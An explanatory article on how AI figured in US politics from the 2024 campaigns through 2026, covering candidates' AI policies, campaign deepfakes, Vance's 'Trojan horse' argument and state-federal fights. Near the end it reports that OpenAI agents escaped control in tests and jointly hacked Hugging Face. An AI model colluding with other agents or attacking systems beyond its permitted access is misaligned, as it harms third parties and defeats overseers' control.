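According to the Center for American Progress Action, a progressive advocacy group, Harris's economic plans included "building new data centers for AI" and reviving the American semiconductor industry. At an event on 22 September she promised businesses "consistent and transparent rules of the road" and less "needless bureaucracy". Either phrase was compatible with keeping Biden's executive order on AI or trimming it. Her campaign was more definite about research. The order had set up a two-year trial of a national program to support Americans who study or develop AI, and Scientific American reported that the campaign had pledged to make it permanent. That pledge was unusually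 easy to check, since the program would lapse after the trial unless it was made permanent.

In the clearest promise, Harris's campaign told Scientific American that it would not use AI-generated images or text in its material. This falls outside the three grades because it isn't about what government should do, but it specified who was bound, and reporters could catch a breach. It also went further than the Biden campaign's enthusiasm in May. Trump, by contrast, was reposting AI-made images on social media. The promise covered what voters would see and left the campaign free to use AI for other work, such as sorting data.

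Harris changed her emphasis more than her policy. In London she had already praised AI's benefits and rejected "the false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation. As nominee she focused on innovation. Interaksyon's *How do Trump and Harris differ on AI policy?* (2024), an explainer produced by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, still described her as likely to be as cautious as Biden in office, and found the two candidates close on technology and national security. Her reasons for the change can only be guessed at. Republicans were saying that her administration's order held back innovation, and she may have seen a line about beating China as an easy, uncontroversial reply. A convention speech also has little room for detail about AI. A voter who knew her only from those two nights would not have learned that she thought AI was dangerous.

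### Should present harms come first?

The best reason to put present harms first is that people can observe them and test the remedies. Scientific American cited a report by the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology in which about 15 percent of American high school students said they had heard of a sexually explicit deepfake of someone connected with their school. If a government bans such images, it can repeat the survey a few years later to see whether the number has fallen, but it can't test a rule meant to prevent extinction this way.

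Fairness is another argument for putting present harms first. Clara Langevin, an AI policy specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that Harris's concerns were valid because bias in AI "can disproportionately harm marginalized communities". People who lose a job or a benefit because of a biased system usually have less money and influence than those who warn about the far future, so a politician who responds to the loudest voices first may never get to them. Alondra Nelson, the former Biden adviser, similarly expected that under Trump, workers would get less help against surveillance by large technology companies.

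A third reason to start with present harms is that it provides practice. To police them, the government needs inspectors who understand AI, companies that are used to answering questions and courts that have heard such cases, all of which would help against worse dangers later. Officials' mistakes would also do far less harm while they are learning to regulate housing software than while they are learning to prevent engineered viruses.

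This last argument only partly works. Civil-rights enforcers mostly act after somebody complains, but a rule against catastrophe has to work before there are any victims. The two jobs also require different skills, so an auditor who can show that a hiring program rejects too many women may not know how to test whether a model can help design a pathogen.

The Center for AI Policy called for stronger action in *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024), published two days after the platform vote. It accepted that Democrats knew about catastrophic risk, and quoted Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, who had asked at a forum in December 2023 whether AI could help create "a deadly novel pathogen". But it complained that the party had done nothing binding about the risk. Apart from the ban on voice impersonation, the group found no means of enforcement in the platform's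 AI passage. It argued that companies could choose whether to follow the AI Safety Institute's guidelines, and that at least one would always race ahead for profit and fame. Since nobody relies on voluntary guidelines to prevent food poisoning or plane crashes, the group said, Congress should require every company to develop AI safely. It named four Democratic senators who had already accepted the need for mandatory evaluations by outside testers.

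The comparison with airliners works well for incentives but less well for what regulators know. Regulators know much about why aircraft crash and can write that knowledge into rules. In 2024 there was no agreed test for whether an AI model was safe, and the institute existed partly to develop one. Democrats could reasonably have said that measurement had to come first and that Congress would make the tests compulsory once they worked. Harris had said something like this in London, when she called voluntary promises a first step toward legislation. The platform did not repeat this, so critics had good reason to think the guidelines were the whole plan.

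Talking about catastrophic risk would also have forced the party to explain why it relied on voluntary guidelines. Those guidelines can seem adequate to a voter who has heard only about fraud and bias, since laws against both already exist, but much weaker to one who has heard that a model might help kill millions of people. Langevin, who defended Harris's concern with bias, also called the risks of new advanced models a big unknown and said that the next administration, under either candidate, "must be assertive".

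## Other 2024 candidates, campaign deepfakes and how little AI featured

Will Hurd, who sought the Republican nomination, proposed a kind of binding rule on powerful AI models that the Democratic platform left out. Few voters probably heard about it, since by September 2023 he had not topped 1 percent in national polls or qualified for a debate, and he soon left the race.

### Hurd's permits

Hurd, a former CIA officer and Texas congressman, sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until he ran for president. When he spoke at Dartmouth College that July, he mostly avoided abortion and guns and talked about AI, which Valley News (2023) called his "pet policy issue". According to Axios' *First AI plan in Republican primary* (2023), he was the first candidate to release an AI policy plan. Other contenders with technology backgrounds, such as Governor Doug Burgum of North Dakota, had avoided specifics.

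The main proposal from Will Hurd's campaign in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* is that powerful models "should need to obtain a permit", as a company does to build "a nuclear power plant or a parking lot". Those permits are very different, since a parking-lot builder shows a local office that the drawings follow known rules, while a nuclear operator has to persuade specialists that the plant is safe. Hurd did not say which kind he meant, or how powerful a model had to be to need one. According to the Washington Examiner, he suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could run the system. NIST writes standards and does not license anyone, so Congress would have had to give it new powers. The version on his website names no agency, which makes it less of a commitment.

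Hurd also framed AI as a race, describing a technology "Cold War" with China and calling for strict controls on exports of sensitive AI technology. Combining these controls with permits for American companies makes sense if the controls slow China more than the permits slow those companies, though he estimated neither effect.

As a candidate, Hurd compared AI's power to nuclear fission, but he warned of catastrophe most explicitly after he quit the race. In an op-ed written after OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman in November 2023, he recalled being "freaked out" by a briefing on the system that became GPT-4. He warned that artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with human-like abilities, could, if unchecked, have consequences "as impactful and irreversible as those of nuclear war", according to The Hill's *Hurd says he was ‘freaked out’ by briefing while on OpenAI board*.

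### Ramaswamy's liability rule and the rest of the Republican field

Vivek Ramaswamy, a biotech entrepreneur, wanted to regulate AI through lawsuits rather than permits. In July 2023 he wrote that "outright bans" were not the answer and that lawmakers should set clear rules on who is liable for AI's unforeseen consequences. By December he was saying that developers should be liable, because this would make them "take the risks into account on the front end", as quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Vivek Ramaswamy Believes that Human Response to AI Poses Greatest Risk*.

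Under a liability rule, no official has to decide in advance which models are dangerous. The company, which knows its product best, pays if it guesses wrong. Ramaswamy's version was also strict, since ordinary negligence law mostly covers harms that a careful person could have foreseen. But it works badly for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. If a company worth $50 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most

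50 ÷ 1,000 = 5 percent

of the harm, so the threat of lawsuits would give it far too little reason to be careful. After an extinction there would be nobody to sue.

Ramaswamy opposed the six-month pause that Elon Musk and others had called for in March 2023. He told Fox News that the United States "can't tie our own hands if China isn't adopting the same constraints", and that a president should instead work on the risks with China through diplomacy. In December he narrowed the condition, saying America should not ban anything China would not ban. The narrower version is compatible with his liability rule, which would burden American companies whether or not China copied it.

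Ramaswamy came close to naming catastrophic risk when he said that AI posed risks to humanity "that may be difficult to reverse", but he did not specify them. Later he argued that the biggest danger was how people respond to AI. As a teenager he had been a line judge at tennis matches, where players argued with the human judges. When machines took over, he said, the players stopped arguing, even though the first machines made visibly bad calls. The AI expert Gary Marcus called this the "weirdest take on AI" he had seen, although he shared some of the worry and objected mainly to Ramaswamy's remedy, a revival of faith and patriotism. The tennis story is a sensible example of people trusting a system too much to check it.

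Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who would later press for state AI laws, mostly opposed regulation in 2023. He argued that the big AI companies wanted rules to protect themselves from competition, and that they trained their systems on "woke data sets". He also said there had "got to be limits", and promised not to let people "be displaced and overtaken by computers", according to Bloomberg's *AI Regulations Would Enrich China, Limit Competition, DeSantis Says* (2023). "Displaced" suggests lost jobs and "overtaken" is vague, so the promise is weak evidence that he feared losing control of AI. He said he could not outline a policy because the technology was changing too fast.

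The other Republicans said less. Neither Nikki Haley, a former ambassador to the United Nations, nor Senator Tim Scott had discussed AI on the campaign trail by August 2023. Haley's spokesman told the Washington Examiner that AI in China's hands was a national security threat and that she would work with technology companies on "ground rules". Chris Christie, the former governor of New Jersey, used ChatGPT as an insult in the first Republican debate, saying he had heard enough from "a guy who sounds like ChatGPT", meaning Ramaswamy (AP, 2023).

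### Phillips and Kennedy

Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman who challenged Biden for the Democratic nomination, promised to be "our first AI president". In January 2024 he told New Hampshire voters that the country had had a century to prepare for climate change but had "months, if not just a couple of years" to prepare for AI. He named economic disruption and "nefarious use" as dangers. He proposed a task force to recommend guardrails and said that "most importantly" people should talk about AI's blessings, according to Fox News. He also complained that members of Congress who did not understand the technology only wanted to regulate it.

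Phillips called Altman a friend and adviser, and Altman's former chief of staff, Matt Krisiloff, co-founded We Deserve Better, a super PAC that supported Phillips. Super PACs may spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Cuenco (2024) noted that Phillips had said little about AI before he met these backers. Gizmodo's *Who Is Dean Phillips* suggested that wealthy donors can get a candidate to say "pretty much whatever you want". The timing fits that suspicion but does not prove it. Krisiloff said he backed Phillips because of Biden's age, and Phillips, who was challenging an 81-year-old president, had his own reasons to talk about the future.

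Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who ran as an independent, once said that AI "could kill us all" if people misused it, according to Gizmodo's *Robert F. Kennedy Jr.’s AI Chatbot Is Borked*. He was making a remark, not proposing a policy, but he explicitly raised extinction, which Ramaswamy and DeSantis stopped short of doing. Phillips, Haley, Scott and Christie did not mention extinction in these statements.

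### Chatbots of the candidates

In January 2024 We Deserve Better, a group supporting Phillips, released Dean.Bot, which answered voters' questions aloud in an imitation of his voice. The group had hired the start-up Delphi to build it on ChatGPT. A notice on the site told visitors that the bot was an AI tool and might get things wrong. OpenAI, whose rules barred political campaigning and impersonating a person without consent, suspended Delphi's account a few days before the New Hampshire primary.

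OpenAI told Spectrum News (2024) that the developer had broken its rules "knowingly". Delphi said it had misread the rules, apologized and banned political uses of its platform. This was the first known case of OpenAI acting against the use of its tools in a campaign, and the company acted after The Washington Post pointed out the rule. Fox Business' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Democrat presidential candidate Dean Phillips* reported that the super PAC had received $1 million from the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman.

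Kennedy's campaign ran a chatbot, apparently built on OpenAI's technology through another company. When asked several times whether vaccines cause autism, it answered that Kennedy believed there was a link. This described his views fairly, but it shows that a campaign chatbot can mislead voters even when it works correctly. The chatbot disappeared after WIRED questioned the campaign and Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. Microsoft denied that anyone had broken its terms.

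### The fake Biden robocall

A much cruder fake reached thousands of New Hampshire homes on the evening of Sunday 21 January, two days after OpenAI suspended Delphi and two days before the primary. A calling company placed 9,581 calls with a message that imitated Biden's voice and told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", although people who vote in a primary can still vote in November.

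Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Phillips, ordered the calls. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a decision by the Federal Communications Commission, reconstructs what he did from emails and an interview:

- Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favorite word of Biden's, to get people's attention.
- He emailed it on Saturday morning to an acquaintance, a street magician, who made the recording with software from the company ElevenLabs and returned two versions a little over an hour later. The magician's fee was $150.
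- He had the calls display the phone number of a former state Democratic chair who was running a campaign to write in Biden's name, so that voters would be more likely to answer.

Phillips's campaign denied any involvement, and according to the law firm Perkins Coie, Kramer admitted acting without Phillips's knowledge.

The FCC ruled on 8 February that existing limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" also cover voices made by AI. In September it fined Kramer $6 million, with one commissioner dissenting. Lingo Telecom, which had carried calls, agreed to pay $1 million. The legal blog Inside Global Tech (2024) pointed out that the FCC fined Kramer under a law on false caller ID, not under the new ruling. He could have faced the same charge if he had hired a human impressionist, although the FCC noted that a cloned voice may help to prove an intent to deceive.

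Kramer admitted making the calls, but in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all 22 charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll that the national party had not sanctioned. Five months later a federal judge ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters and barred him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls* reported that he refused to pay the voters or the FCC.

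Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI and called it "my one good deed this year". His explanation is harder to believe because he disguised the calls with someone else's phone number, and the press reported it only after the magician had told NBC News who hired him.

The FCC's ruling on AI voices has had a more lasting effect than the fine. In August 2026, the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC for permission to use AI voices in political calls to cellphones without prior consent. The FCC had "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

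### Taylor Swift and other fakes

Some of the fakes came from the campaigns and their allies. In 2023 Republicans released an advertisement with AI-made scenes of a future after Biden's re-election, and an account promoting DeSantis posted AI images of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former government scientist whom many Republicans disliked.

In August 2024 Trump, who had warned about fakes for months, shared a false endorsement by the singer Taylor Swift on his own social network and wrote that he accepted it. On 10 September, just after the debate between Trump and Harris, Swift endorsed Harris on Instagram. She wrote that the fake had stirred her fears about AI and misinformation and had convinced her to be open about how she would vote. The fake backfired to some extent, though few people have Swift's audience. GZERO's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* cited the Swift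 fakes and the robocall as examples of what voters first had to contend with in 2024.

AI also misled voters through chatbot errors. After Biden withdrew, a chatbot falsely told users of the social network X that Harris could not replace him on the ticket. *Chatbots spread false information* (Tisler and Clapman, 2024), written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes the incident.

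None of these episodes visibly changed a result. Biden won the New Hampshire primary as a write-in candidate despite the calls, although nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of them.

### How much attention AI received

In late August 2024 the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for binding safety rules, reviewed campaign websites to measure how much candidates said about AI. It covered the presidential tickets and Senate candidates in battleground states and open races. Its *Campaign AI Scorecard* gives each a red, yellow or green light. Red means the website has no clear statement on AI policy, and the grades do not depend on whether the group agreed with the candidate. Only 4 of the 30 websites had a clear position on AI, and most never mentioned it, according to the group's *Stoplight Report* (2024).

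That is good evidence that AI was a minor subject in Senate races, but weaker evidence about the presidential race, because nearly all the sites belonged to Senate candidates and Harris had been running for president for only about a month. Websites also leave out what candidates say at rallies and what parties put in their platforms.

In *Presidential Candidates Disappointingly Quiet on AI* (2024), the Center for AI Policy criticized ABC News for asking no question about AI in the debate and noted that the only mention was Harris's single line about competing with China. AI also got little attention at the conventions. Trump's reference to it in his acceptance speech was so short that GZERO reported he had not mentioned it.

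The group argued that candidates were ignoring what voters wanted, and cited a poll in which 62 percent of Americans said they were worried that AI would try to destroy or take over civilization. In a Pew Research Center survey that the Center for AI Policy quoted, 59 percent of Trump supporters and 51 percent of Biden supporters said that more AI in daily life was bad for society. But these polls didn't measure the issue's salience, meaning how much it weighs in voters' choices. Somebody can say they are worried about AI when asked and still vote on prices or immigration. In July 2024, Fortune carried an Associated Press report that AI had become a popular topic of discussion but not yet a top concern for voters.

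In *The Coming AI Backlash* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, called AI policy "a total nonfactor in the 2024 presidential election". He also noted that AI was missing even from Gallup's latest list of the issues Americans consider most important. He is probably right about the election as far as votes are concerned. The candidate with the most detailed plan could not reach 1 percent, Phillips's promise to be the first AI president did not save his campaign, and neither nominee made AI a main theme.

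"Total" goes too far as a description of the whole election. In *A Preview of AI Priorities Under the Next Presidential Administration* (2024), the law firm Mintz called 2024 the first election in which both nominees were vocal about their AI priorities, and said both parties' platforms covered the subject. Trump had also promised to repeal Biden's order, and the winner of an election can settle an issue even if it moved few votes.

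## The case for speed: Trump in office, Vance and Rubio

Since Trump returned to office in January 2025 and cancelled Biden's AI order, his administration has argued that AI is a new industrial revolution and that heavy regulation would hand control of it to a few large companies or to China. Vice President J.D. Vance has made this case most fully. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a guide for the AI news site Transformer, includes both Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio among the leading potential candidates for 2028.

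### Vance in Paris, February 2025

Vance set out the position on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley Park meeting. He told the world leaders there that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists the administration's four priorities:

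- **American leadership.** American AI should be the world's gold standard, and companies should build the most powerful systems in the United States.
- **Light regulation.** Excessive rules "could kill a transformative industry", as Fox News (2025) quoted him.
- **No ideological bias.** American AI must not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship".
- **Gains for workers.** AI should create jobs, and workers should have a seat at the table in every major federal decision about it.

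Vance compared AI to the steam engine and to Bessemer steel, the cheap steel of the nineteenth century. According to lmmx's *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025), he said the AI revolution could be stopped by regulation that scares innovators away from taking risks, or by "massive players" who dominate AI and use it to censor people or control their thoughts.

Vance linked the two dangers with an argument he had made in the Senate in 2024, that regulation can entrench the largest companies. He said politicians who want the most aggressive rules should notice how often the people asking for them already lead the market. In the captions of a video on Dailymotion, he says that when a "massive incumbent" requests safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. His example was the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law.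 He said that under it small firms face endless compliance costs or risk huge fines, and that some block European users.

On jobs, Vance said that AI "will never replace human beings", according to the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*. He expected most early uses, in law, medicine and manufacturing, to supplement people's work, and he expected higher productivity to bring better wages and benefits. In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, he said that banks employed more tellers after cash machines were introduced, doing somewhat different work, although people had predicted that the machines would eliminate tellers.

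The example is good but incomplete. The number of tellers grew for decades after cash machines took over part of the job, but it has fallen since about 2010 as banking by phone took over much of the rest. Vance's "never" assumes that AI will take over only part of a job, as cash machines did, and the history of tellers gives no reason to expect that.

Vance said that safety concerns would not "go out the window", but that governments should focus on opportunity. He ended by comparing AI to a saber that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. Such weapons, he said, are dangerous in the wrong hands and tools of liberty in the right ones. The comparison covers misuse well, since the remedy is to keep the weapon from bad people, but it leaves out loss of control because a saber cannot act on its own.

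Free-market groups liked the speech. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a case for "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may try new technology without asking the government first. But the AI expert Gary Marcus had predicted that governments would get too close to the companies, accept their hype and end up with little or no regulation, and his *Everything I warned about in Taming Silicon Valley* treated the speech as near confirmation.

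A common argument for speed is that earlier generations also feared technology that turned out well. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) describes a cartoon of a Western Union lineman dying in a tangle of electric wires, and says it was good that nobody imposed a moratorium on electricity in 1889. That is a fair point against a ban, but after a lineman's death that October, New York cut down dangerous overhead lines, and electricity still spread. The episode therefore supports regulating specific hazards about as well as it supports speed.

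### Vance on catastrophe: from "I don't know" to Frankenstein

Vance has been less dismissive of catastrophic forecasts in interviews than he was in Paris. Douthat asked him whether the US government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then end up subject to Chinese AI. He left open the possibility of losing control and doubted only that one country could respond to it alone.

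A new frontier model also made the tone Vance had set in Paris harder to keep. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported in 2026 that the model had led officials to reconsider the idea of AI safety, which they had "all but sneered" at a year earlier.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, and other technology leaders agreed. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* reports that Vance, responding on 14 September, acknowledged "obviously risks to AI" but said it felt "a little bit weird" that so many frontier companies were "begging the government to regulate them". He said it seemed a bit like a "Trojan horse". He also said that the administration wanted to "regulate smartly" and stay ahead of China, and that Congress and the White House should agree on any rules so that they would last. He did not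 say what a smart rule would require.

He went further at a Los Angeles summit that was part of All-In, a business and technology podcast. He asked why people at the frontier of AI said they had built Frankenstein and then proposed "a one-world governance structure". "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said, according to NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*. If it was too late to stop, he said, they should build defenses. He complained that Anthropic's newest models included a powerful hacking tool, and that companies desperate to defend themselves against it could not get access.

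The demand for access is the most practical part of Vance's argument. A hospital that could run the tool on its own network might find security holes before a criminal did. The same tool also finds holes for attackers, so each new user adds to the risk of a leak. Government could help decide whom to trust with the tool and how quickly to give them access, but Vance presented this as a job for the companies.

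Vance's advice to "stop" is harder to reconcile with the rest of his position. If one American laboratory stopped, its rivals would carry on, which is why Amodei asked for coordination. If all the American laboratories stopped, China would gain the advantage Vance wants to deny it. He may have meant the line as a rebuke for hypocrisy, which has some force, because people who say their own product might destroy the world owe an explanation of why they are still making it.

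### Trump: "things that won't happen"

Trump was more dismissive than Vance. On 13 September, at his golf resort in Ireland, he told reporters that "we can put guardrails" but that "negative forces", which he did not name, were "bringing up things that won't happen". Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) notes that industry pioneers had raised the same concerns. Trump added that "whoever wins AI wins", and suggested that winning would help deal with the risks.

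That week Trump also wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX". Digi24's *Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*, a Romanian report that draws on the Guardian, contrasts this with Vance's willingness to consider that the risk might be real. Trump had taken no side on an AI takeover in 2024, but by 2026 he was denying the risk. He expected AI to drive more economic growth than oil, gold or the internet.

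In another post, he described a strong and smart president as the only guardrail that AI needs, as *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026) reports. The claim has some merit, because a president can act in a day, whereas Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law after years of bills, and a fixed rule can miss a danger that its drafters never imagined. But a president can act only on what he knows, and Trump had cancelled the reports that Biden's order required from AI companies. A president who relies on his own judgment needs such information more than one who relies on rules. Relying on the president's judgment is also risky because his successor may be neither strong nor smart.

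On 29 September Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) explains his claims from a critic's perspective, arguing that once the administration treats America's technological lead as a matter of national security, it can describe any slowdown as a danger in itself. His supporters would accept most of that description. They think the danger is real, and that Americans would have less say over AI if China led.

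All of these statements are remarks except the vow, which is a loose position. Trump did not say which rules would count as stifling.

### Rubio

Rubio has said much less than Vance about AI, and mostly as a diplomat. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, he listed advanced AI, commercial space travel and industrial automation among the fields in which the United States and Europe should work together to build a new "Western century". His message resembled the part of Vance's Paris speech about AI's opportunities, but his tone was friendlier. Rubio has also opposed foreign control over American technology companies. In December 2025, his department barred five Europeans, including a former EU commissioner, from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech.

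Rubio has a longer record on near-term harms. As a senator in 2018, he warned that a hostile country could use a realistic fake video to disrupt an American election. In the summer of 2025, an impostor used AI to imitate his voice and writing style in messages to foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. This history might make him more receptive than Vance to rules on impersonation, but that is a guess.

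Rubio's views on AI may matter less if Vance runs. Rubio told Vanity Fair in December 2025 that if Vance ran, Vance would be the nominee and Rubio would be among the first to support him.

### Testing the "Trojan horse"

Vance's "Trojan horse" argument is that big AI companies ask for rules because they would gain from them, so the public should distrust their warnings. This part of his case bears most directly on catastrophic risk, because it gives listeners a reason to discount the people who warn about it. The argument is older than his vice presidency. Fortune (2023) quoted the investor Marc Andreessen as saying that companies usually fight regulators, but that this time "the wolf is being invited into the henhouse".

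Large AI companies could gain from regulation because its costs can fall harder on smaller rivals. If a testing rule cost each company $5 million a year, it would take 0.05 percent of the revenue of a company that takes in $10 billion and 25 percent for one that takes in $20 million. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, calls this "pulling up the ladder". TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* raised a similar worry, that rules shaped with the big laboratories could hurt smaller rivals.

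Whether a rule favors the leading companies depends largely on the rule, though. Those companies bore the direct costs of Biden's reporting requirement, for example. A slowdown is harder to judge. If only the leading company slows, its rivals catch up, but if everyone slows together, the leader may keep its lead for longer. Vance did not say which rule he had in mind or, as IANS noted, what he thought the companies hoped to gain.

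AI companies have also been inconsistent in asking for regulation. On the day of Vance's Paris speech, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had dismissed the need for further restrictions in Europe. If the leading companies expected every rule to protect them, Altman should have welcomed those restrictions too. A defender of Vance can answer that companies want only the rules they help to write. That is plausible, but it is an argument for keeping companies from helping to write the rules.

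Vance himself supplied the best evidence against his suspicion that AI companies' requests for regulation were a Trojan horse. Only days after voicing that suspicion about the companies in general, he said on the All-In podcast that everyone he knew described Amodei as "very earnest", and that Amodei's concern was "not about regulatory capture", the term for an industry bending regulation to its own benefit.

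The suspicion might still be right about other executives, or about how people use a sincere warning. From the New World, a newsletter that defended the Paris speech, points to close ties between the nonprofits that want the strictest rules and one major AI company. Brundage left OpenAI partly so that people would take his policy views more seriously, and in *Emergency blog post* he agrees that regulatory capture is a reasonable worry. But he observes that executives still raise catastrophic risks under Trump, when they have little to gain by it, and that people outside the big companies share the concern.

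TechRadar proposed judging companies' sincerity by whether they make sacrifices, and complained that none had named a model it would delay. But two weeks later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a new model after internal safety tests.

**Does a self-interested warning count for nothing?** This is the weakest step. A roofer who says that the roof leaks wants the work, and the roof may still leak. Some invented numbers show how much the motive should matter. Suppose that someone thinks a danger has a 5 percent chance of being real. Companies would warn about it 90 percent of the time if it were real, and 60 percent of the time if it were not, because warnings bring them useful rules. After a warning, the chance that the danger is real is

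(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.045 ÷ 0.615 ≈ 7 percent.

The warning has changed the estimate only slightly, so Vance is right that it proves little. If companies would warn equally often whether or not the danger was real, the estimate would stay at 5 percent. Self-interest can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it does not make the warning evidence of safety, and it does not support Trump's claim that these things "won't happen".

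Employees who leave in alarm, such as Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, have less to gain from rules that protect their old employer. They can also report things that outsiders cannot see, such as whether a company skipped a test, and an investigator can check those reports. Their forecasts deserve less weight than these reports, because an industry with thousands of researchers will probably contain some who expect the worst, whatever the truth, and colleagues who talk all day can share a mistake. According to Digi24, Coxon conceded that it was very hard to convey specific scenarios in which AI kills everyone.

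Digi24 also reports that OpenAI lost control of hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) during tests that summer, and that the agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is far from extinction, but it is evidence of risk whatever the answer to Vance's question about who benefits from regulation.

The Trojan horse argument is still useful, but only as advice about drafting laws. Legislators should ask what a rule would cost a company with twenty employees, and should not let the largest companies write it.

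### Distrust of large companies, and freedom for them

Stokel-Walker calls Vance "the AI accelerationist who doesn't trust Silicon Valley", and observes that Vance wants to give a lot of freedom to companies whose power he dislikes. Vance could answer that competition controls big companies better than officials do, and that light regulation keeps competitors alive. This argument is stronger in markets that start-ups can enter cheaply than in frontier AI, where one training run can cost more than most start-ups will ever raise, so there would be few competitors even without regulation.

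The administration has also been selective about the freedom it gives AI companies. In 2026 Anthropic refused to sign a contract unless the Defense Department promised not to use its technology for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department labeled the company a "supply chain threat", which, according to Reason, would have forced Amazon, Google and others to cut business ties with it. An official complained about depending on a provider that wanted to "insert their policy preferences" into military operations. That is a serious worry about private power, and Vance's populist side ought to share it. But the government trusted Anthropic to decide how fast to build AI while refusing to let it limit how the military could use it.

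Vance's third priority, AI without ideological bias, creates a similar problem. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that might be expected to welcome his views on regulation, warned that foreign customers will stop trusting American AI if it reflects the ruling party's preferences.

David Plouffe, the Democratic strategist who managed Barack Obama's 2008 campaign, predicts that Vance will break with the industry. The American Conservative's *Potential Vance Challengers Adopt AI Criticism Ahead Of ’28* reports that likely rivals for the Republican nomination, including Senator Ted Cruz and Governor Ron DeSantis, are already criticizing AI or the technology industry. That gives Vance a reason to join them, and he could use the "Frankenstein" phrase to do so. But the article also predicts that he will campaign as a technology optimist, because he believes AI development is good and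 government should encourage it. Galbraith thinks Vance's scepticism differs from Trump's view more in tone than in substance.

His record since Paris supports the second forecast. He has criticized the companies' motives several times without calling for a rule that would bind them. He also reportedly had a role in returning Jensen Huang as head of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Stokel-Walker. If he committed to a specific law on frontier AI, with duties that the largest companies oppose, that would be good evidence that Plouffe is right.

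## The case for protecting jobs, children and communities

Unlike the Trump administration, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, both potential Republican candidates, argue that when the federal government leaves AI companies alone, the companies benefit while workers, children and towns are harmed. Many of the Democrats who may run in 2028 make a similar case. They think a campaign should be about near-term harms, because voters already feel them and governments already know how to tax companies, insure workers and inspect products.

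### Two Republicans against the White House

In 2023 DeSantis thought that the largest AI companies wanted regulation, but he now thinks they gain from having no rules. In November 2025 Republicans in Congress were again considering preemption, a federal rule that would override state laws on AI. DeSantis wrote on X that preemption would be a subsidy to Big Tech and would stop states from protecting children from predatory apps or residents from data centers that strain power and water supplies. The next month Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. DeSantis held that an executive order cannot override a state legislature, though an act of Congress could.

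That December DeSantis asked Florida's legislature for an AI "bill of rights" and limits on data centers. Parents would be able to read their children's conversations with chatbots, and insurers could not rely on AI alone to deny a claim. Utilities could not charge residents more to supply very large data centers, and local governments could reject the centers. The proposals are clear about whom they would bind, but they would apply only in Florida. As president, he would need Congress to do most of this.

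Hawley has worked on federal law, usually with a Democrat. His main bills cover three different risks:

- **Children.** The GUARD Act, which he introduced in October 2025 with Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, would bar companies from offering minors AI companions, chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. Companies would have to check users' ages.
- **Jobs.** Under a bill with Mark Warner of Virginia, major companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the data, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*.
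- **Catastrophic risk.** Another bill with Blumenthal would make developers of the most advanced systems take part in a federal testing program before release.

Hawley's dispute with his party's leaders is over whose interests they serve. In July 2025 he opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws that Republicans had put in a budget bill, and the Senate removed the ban 99 to 1. That September he told a conservative conference that the AI revolution was working against working people and for a rich elite. Some activists on the right agree. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* describes protests against data centers by Humans First, a group whose chair is a longtime figure in the Tea Party movement. People close to the administration say the group has no influence within it.

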